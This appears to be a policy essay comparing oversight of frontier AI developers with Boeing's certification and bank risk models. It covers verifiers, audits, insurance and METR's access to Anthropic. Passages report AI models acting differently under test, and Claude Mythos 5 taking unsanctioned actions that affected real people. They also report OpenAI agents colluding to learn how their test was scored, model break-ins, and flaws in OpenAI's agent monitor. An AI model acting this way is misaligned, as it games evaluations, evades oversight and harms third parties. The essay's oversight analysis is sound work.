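| Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act | Government | A licensed IVO | A court, at the request of a federal or state attorney general |
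| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department, with methods that each IVO proposes | A licensed IVO that the developer retains | The secretary of commerce, by emergency order |

Of the developers' current proposals, OpenAI's is the closest to Schmidt's position, though it is much weaker. OpenAI accepts an outside auditor but leaves open what counts as safe enough. An auditor who can judge only whether a developer measured its risks properly has no grounds to object to their size. Neither aviation nor banking left the acceptable level of risk open in this way. The FAA writes the standards a design must meet, and even under Basel II the regulator fixed the formula that turned a bank's estimates into required capital.

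### Independent audits and direct public testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on auditors' access to information and calls for them to examine a developer's internal records, training processes, security and decision-making, as well as its models. It rejects public transparency as a sufficient check because some of this information should stay secret. The paper's 48 authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

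They cite Boeing's conflict of interest as a reason to distrust self-assessment, which they write has a "checkered track record in many industries". That fairly describes the two precedents, in which firms' own checks worked tolerably for years and then failed badly. They are also reluctant to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed, so they look to private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit.

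The paper's most useful idea is a four-level scale of confidence. At the first level, which the paper describes as the best current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An "independent audit" in 2026 therefore could not rule out that a developer had misled its auditor, roughly as JPMorgan misled its supervisor in 2012 by leaving figures out of its reports.

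An older study gives government a larger role. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields that included aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. It examined who developed each audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm was large and uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive.

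Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work. Private auditors could review security and management and run simpler tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues suggested teams of government staff, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer, because they did not expect officials to manage alone.

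The study's description of aviation, in which public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps, is misleading. The manufacturer collects most of the evidence for a new design, and its employees judge much of it. The description better fits the narrow task the study used as its example, the certification of airworthiness. In 2024 the FAA was itself issuing the certificate for every new 737 MAX and 787.

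Correcting the error weakens the study's pattern, because aviation was one of its two clearest examples of a dangerous industry with close public involvement. The recommendation also depended on the assumption that an arrangement works well when the auditor's strengths match the industry's risks. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked, and the 737 MAX shows that practice can differ greatly from the arrangement on paper. Their argument for public testing where harm would fall on outsiders still has force, but it rests more on reasoning about who would be harmed than on the industries they surveyed.

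The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside AI developers, on the model of federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. It responds to the argument that only industry has the necessary expertise mainly by appealing to courage and to the country's record with other dangerous technologies. Bank supervisors do station staff inside the largest banks, but the examiners at JPMorgan failed to follow up warning signs during the London Whale episode. Working on site lets examiners request more information, but they still need enough expertise to know what to request.

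### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The main objection to IVOs is that developers would normally choose and pay them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies before 2008. Banks that issued mortgage securities could take their business to the agency most likely to give a high rating, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. Competition among IVOs, which is supposed to improve their methods, could lower their standards in the same way.

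The comparison is apt, and the problem would arise even if every verifier were honest, because a developer that could work out which verifier would miss a danger could hire that one. Suppose there are five IVOs, the most Connecticut's pilot allows, and each one's method has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

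Boeing's authorized representatives were its own employees, so their conflict of interest was more direct than that of an IVO, which would be a separate firm with other clients. But only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so losing a single client could still be very costly.

Fathom replies that the bill sets one public standard for all verifiers and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. Weil answers that policing the verifiers would require a public body with enough expertise to challenge their judgments, and that a government with such a body would have much less reason to hire verifiers. For a catastrophic risk, revoking the licence might also come too late, because the failure that exposed a lax verifier might be the catastrophe itself.

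Under the bill, the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, without waiting for a failure, to see whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced. An IVO would have to certify that it had no conflict of interest, and developers could not make payment for the separate yearly audit depend on its result. A developer could still choose the IVO it expects to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with standard terms that prevent shopping for auditors, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. Anthropic has suggested paying from a common fund. If a public body assigned the verifier and paid it from such a fund, most of Weil's objection would no longer apply.

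Weil would prefer to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money, so it has reason to hire competent specialists and listen to them. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company that supporters of IVOs often cite, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who wanted to know whether electrical equipment was safe. The government would need only to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires no knowledge of AI.

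This is a clever way around the expertise argument, but it works least well for the largest harms. Weil acknowledges that an insurer that could never pay for an extreme catastrophe has little more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he would add public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during testing, would reduce the chance of extreme ones.

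Thomas is more sceptical. He notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries cover of between $750 million and $2 billion, and that insurers took decades to make much difference to cybersecurity. Weil cites aviation as a success for insurers, who long made cover depend on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications. But cover on that scale did not prevent the 737 MAX from entering service with a flaw. An insurer that asks for an airworthiness certificate relies on the regulator's judgement, and the 737 MAX's regulator had relied on Boeing.

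Weil thinks Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, though the amendment would have to be substantial. He wants verifiers to be liable for false assessments, but the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

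### Law and practice in late 2026

American law still leaves most of the checking to developers. California, New York and Illinois require them to write and publish their own safety frameworks. At the federal level, CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

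On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that added a second voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

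The order is evidence against Schmidt's claim, because it assigns the testing to an agency that knows more about some kinds of cyberattack than most developers do. Ball doubts that security agencies should act as general regulators, but he agrees that the government has most of the relevant knowledge about certain threats, such as foreign attempts to hack the developers.

Outsiders cannot judge how good the testing is. Officials finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

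The arrangement was also less voluntary in June than the order implies. The government cited national security when it made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger and said rival models could do the same things. Ball reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. He calls the result a de facto licensing system. Boeing and the banks had published rules to follow, but Ball says nobody, including the administration, knew what an AI developer had to do to pass.

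Congress had not replaced this system by autumn. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Other House committees and panels had been more active, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

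## Where AI resembles aviation and banking, and where it differs

As of late 2026, American law leaves AI developers to do most of their own safety checking, much as earlier rules did with Boeing and the large banks. Those cases are a good guide to AI only if the fields are alike in the ways that mattered. Relying on a firm's own checks is easiest to defend when outsiders could not do the work as well and when somebody would notice if the firm got it wrong. The last column of the table gives an assessment of AI against those two conditions.

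| Feature | Aircraft certification | Bank models | Frontier AI | Case for relying on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | The FAA writes the design rules and ranks failures by severity | Regulators fix the formula and what the model must estimate | Developers write most of their own | Weaker |
| Outcome data | Crashes, which are rare but thoroughly investigated | Daily trading losses and yearly defaults | Test scores and some incidents, but no record of catastrophes | Weaker |
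| Second overseer | Foreign authorities can ground an aircraft | Foreign supervisors, and comparisons across countries | Britain tests by agreement, and the EU has legal powers | Weaker, though less so in the EU |
| Number of firms | Two main makers of large airliners | Dozens of large banks | Perhaps a dozen | Slightly weaker |
| Speed of change | Five to eight years for a new airliner | Positions change daily, models more slowly | New models every few months | Stronger |
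| Power to demand information | Strong | Strong, with examiners inside the largest banks | Weak in the US and Britain, strong on paper in the EU | Weaker |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and crew, with heavy costs for the maker | Creditors, taxpayers and the wider economy | Potentially anyone | Weaker |

The lack of agreed standards for AI is a good reason to ask developers to help write them, but a poor reason to let developers do the checking. In aviation and banking, firms with delegated authority applied somebody else's rules. When FAA engineers objected to a representative's finding about a fuel system, they could point to a regulation. An evaluator who disagrees with an AI developer can often point only to the developer's own policy, which the developer can change. Barkett and colleagues observe that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists.

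The most serious gap for AI is the lack of outcome data. A bank supervisor can count the days when losses exceeded VaR without knowing how the model works, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to count in the same way. If a developer's models had a 1% chance of causing one each year, ten years without one would still be about 90% likely. Lesser incidents provide some evidence, and outsiders sometimes notice them, but the developer usually holds the records that explain what happened.

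Having more than one regulator mattered in the 737 MAX case. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March. Foreign regulators did not need to know the aircraft as well as Boeing did to decide that two similar crashes in five months justified grounding it.

The small number of AI developers makes close public oversight more practical, and Stein and colleagues recommend more direct public involvement when there are few developers and the risks are high and uncertain. But having few developers also leaves fewer firms to compare. The Basel Committee could compare 32 banks' estimates for the same borrower, whereas each AI developer makes claims about its own models.

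The speed of AI progress is the best argument for relying on developers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. An outside review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. METR, the nonprofit that wrote the review, estimates that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 16 weeks. The review was careful and useful, but the models it described were about one doubling out of date.

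The developers' advantage in knowledge is also smaller than Boeing's was. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, as Barkett and colleagues point out, while the leading AI companies are little more than a decade old and build systems that are harder to understand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, describes one result. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed at the time.

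AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, and experience with aircraft or bank risk models does not prepare an overseer for that. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both found that newer Claude models behaved better than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5, in tests of unsanctioned behaviour. They disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain the improvement, but so might the newer models' ability to recognise a test.

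### What METR found when developers let it in

METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies offers the best evidence of what outsiders can do with access. For the study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), this included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

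METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses its own risks. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The October review concerned misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight claims to argue that the risk is low. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice.

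Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

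The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, and the same report could not be reused for the next generation. Three outsiders reached this view by reading the company's argument closely. Anyone who read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than the evidence justified.

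### The dispute over a factor of two

In its largest assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a developer's models help build their successors, the developer's lead over the people checking it could grow quickly.

METR sent a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also provided test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but used free computing credits from the company. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

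Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
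| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figures are open to considerable dispute. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

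In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait for a training run. The staff also had no consensus on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. They knew the work better than anyone outside the company, but they could not tell from that how fast the company as a whole was moving.

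METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe Anthropic's speed-up from AI. In its public report, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version METR read gave a central estimate slightly under two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

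The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

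Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted evidence. She concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but the arithmetic is close. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. Cotra notes that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

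Bank supervisors would recognise this pattern, in which a company set out its doubts in private but gave the public a more confident statement that kept it on the side of a threshold that suited it. Nothing suggests that the public statement was false, and honest people could have written it. But a reader needed both versions to see how much the public one relied on judgement.

### What Anthropic withheld

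Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

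The company's reason for not publishing the evidence is plausible, and a safety group would hardly want to help every developer go faster. But a public overseer could read the evidence without publishing it. Bank supervisors routinely hold confidential data of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

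Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A supervisor with legal powers could have insisted on the check.

Still, the terms have improved. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. For the November assessment, METR could also tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on redacted evidence.

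### Incidents and the records behind them

METR has also investigated events after they happened. In August 2026 it published a brief study of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated during the July break-in at Hugging Face. The study found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but it could hardly have learned that motive from its own records. METR's president described the incident to a Senate subcommittee the following month, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

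METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed the ones that affected live systems, but that METR has not verified this.

A request for records can be useful even before an outsider reads them. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

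Anthropic's experts had looked for the problem in good faith and with every advantage, but they missed part of it until outsiders asked to see the files. Nobody at METR needed special knowledge of Claude for this to happen.

Outside testers can also cause harm. The same evaluation partner built the tests in those four incidents, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. Checking a model requires expertise in containing it, which evaluators do not always have either.

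### Public testing bodies

METR is a private nonprofit, so its record does not show that governments could do the same work. The closest government equivalent is Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, a large number for a public body in this field. But no British law requires developers to give it their models, so it tests them by agreement.

The institute has used that access to find serious problems. When it tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards switched off, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a standard practice it has since had to change. It published its findings in August and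 released a further independent report in October, alongside Anthropic's analysis. A public body therefore found, disclosed and kept investigating a problem with one of the most capable models in the world.

CAISI, the American counterpart, also depends on voluntary agreements, and in 2026 it suffered from the low pay and unstable leadership that Ball described. It cannot stop a release on its own authority, although the government stopped the release of Fable 5.

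The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on the safety of these models. METR gives it technical assistance, which suggests that the office does not yet have all the expertise it needs.

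Britain therefore has more of the skill, while the EU has more of the power. Both bodies are small compared with the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need, and even the FAA's far larger certification service struggled to oversee Boeing. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide, though. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about 28 weeks of one person's full-time work, and its small team, which had good access, learned more about Anthropic than a large team could have learned from the company's public statements.

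### Is access enough?

One reading of this record is that outsiders can judge developers' claims once they have access. The change in METR's expectations supports this reading. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. Between August and October the evaluators saw the internal data, while their skills stayed much the same.

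Several of the most useful checks were simple. Comparing a private report with its public version and asking for a complete set of transcripts both take care, but neither requires experience of training a frontier model. They resemble counting a bank's exceptions or asking for its spreadsheet. The hardest question, how much of the acceleration came from AI, required specialist judgement, but Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on the answer.

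Alternatively, METR may succeed only because it is not fully an outsider. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who helped write the October review, used to work at OpenAI. The November team depended on Anthropic's researchers to explain what the data meant. One member of that team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

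This objection is partly right, but it gives little support to the claim that only industry can check its products. When people change jobs, they take their knowledge with them, so it is no longer confined to the firm. Bank examiners and FAA engineers also learn from the people they oversee, and many FAA engineers came from industry. A greater worry is that this knowledge may go out of date, as it did at the FAA, and may do so much faster in AI. Evaluators who had to go back to developers to update it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

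The more serious limit is that METR depends on companies' permission. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It has examined only developers that agreed to let it in, and they may be the ones with least to hide. Its success with them is weak evidence of how it would fare against a company that meant to mislead it. In 2012, JPMorgan's supervisor had legal powers and staff inside the bank, but it failed to notice when the reports stopped arriving.
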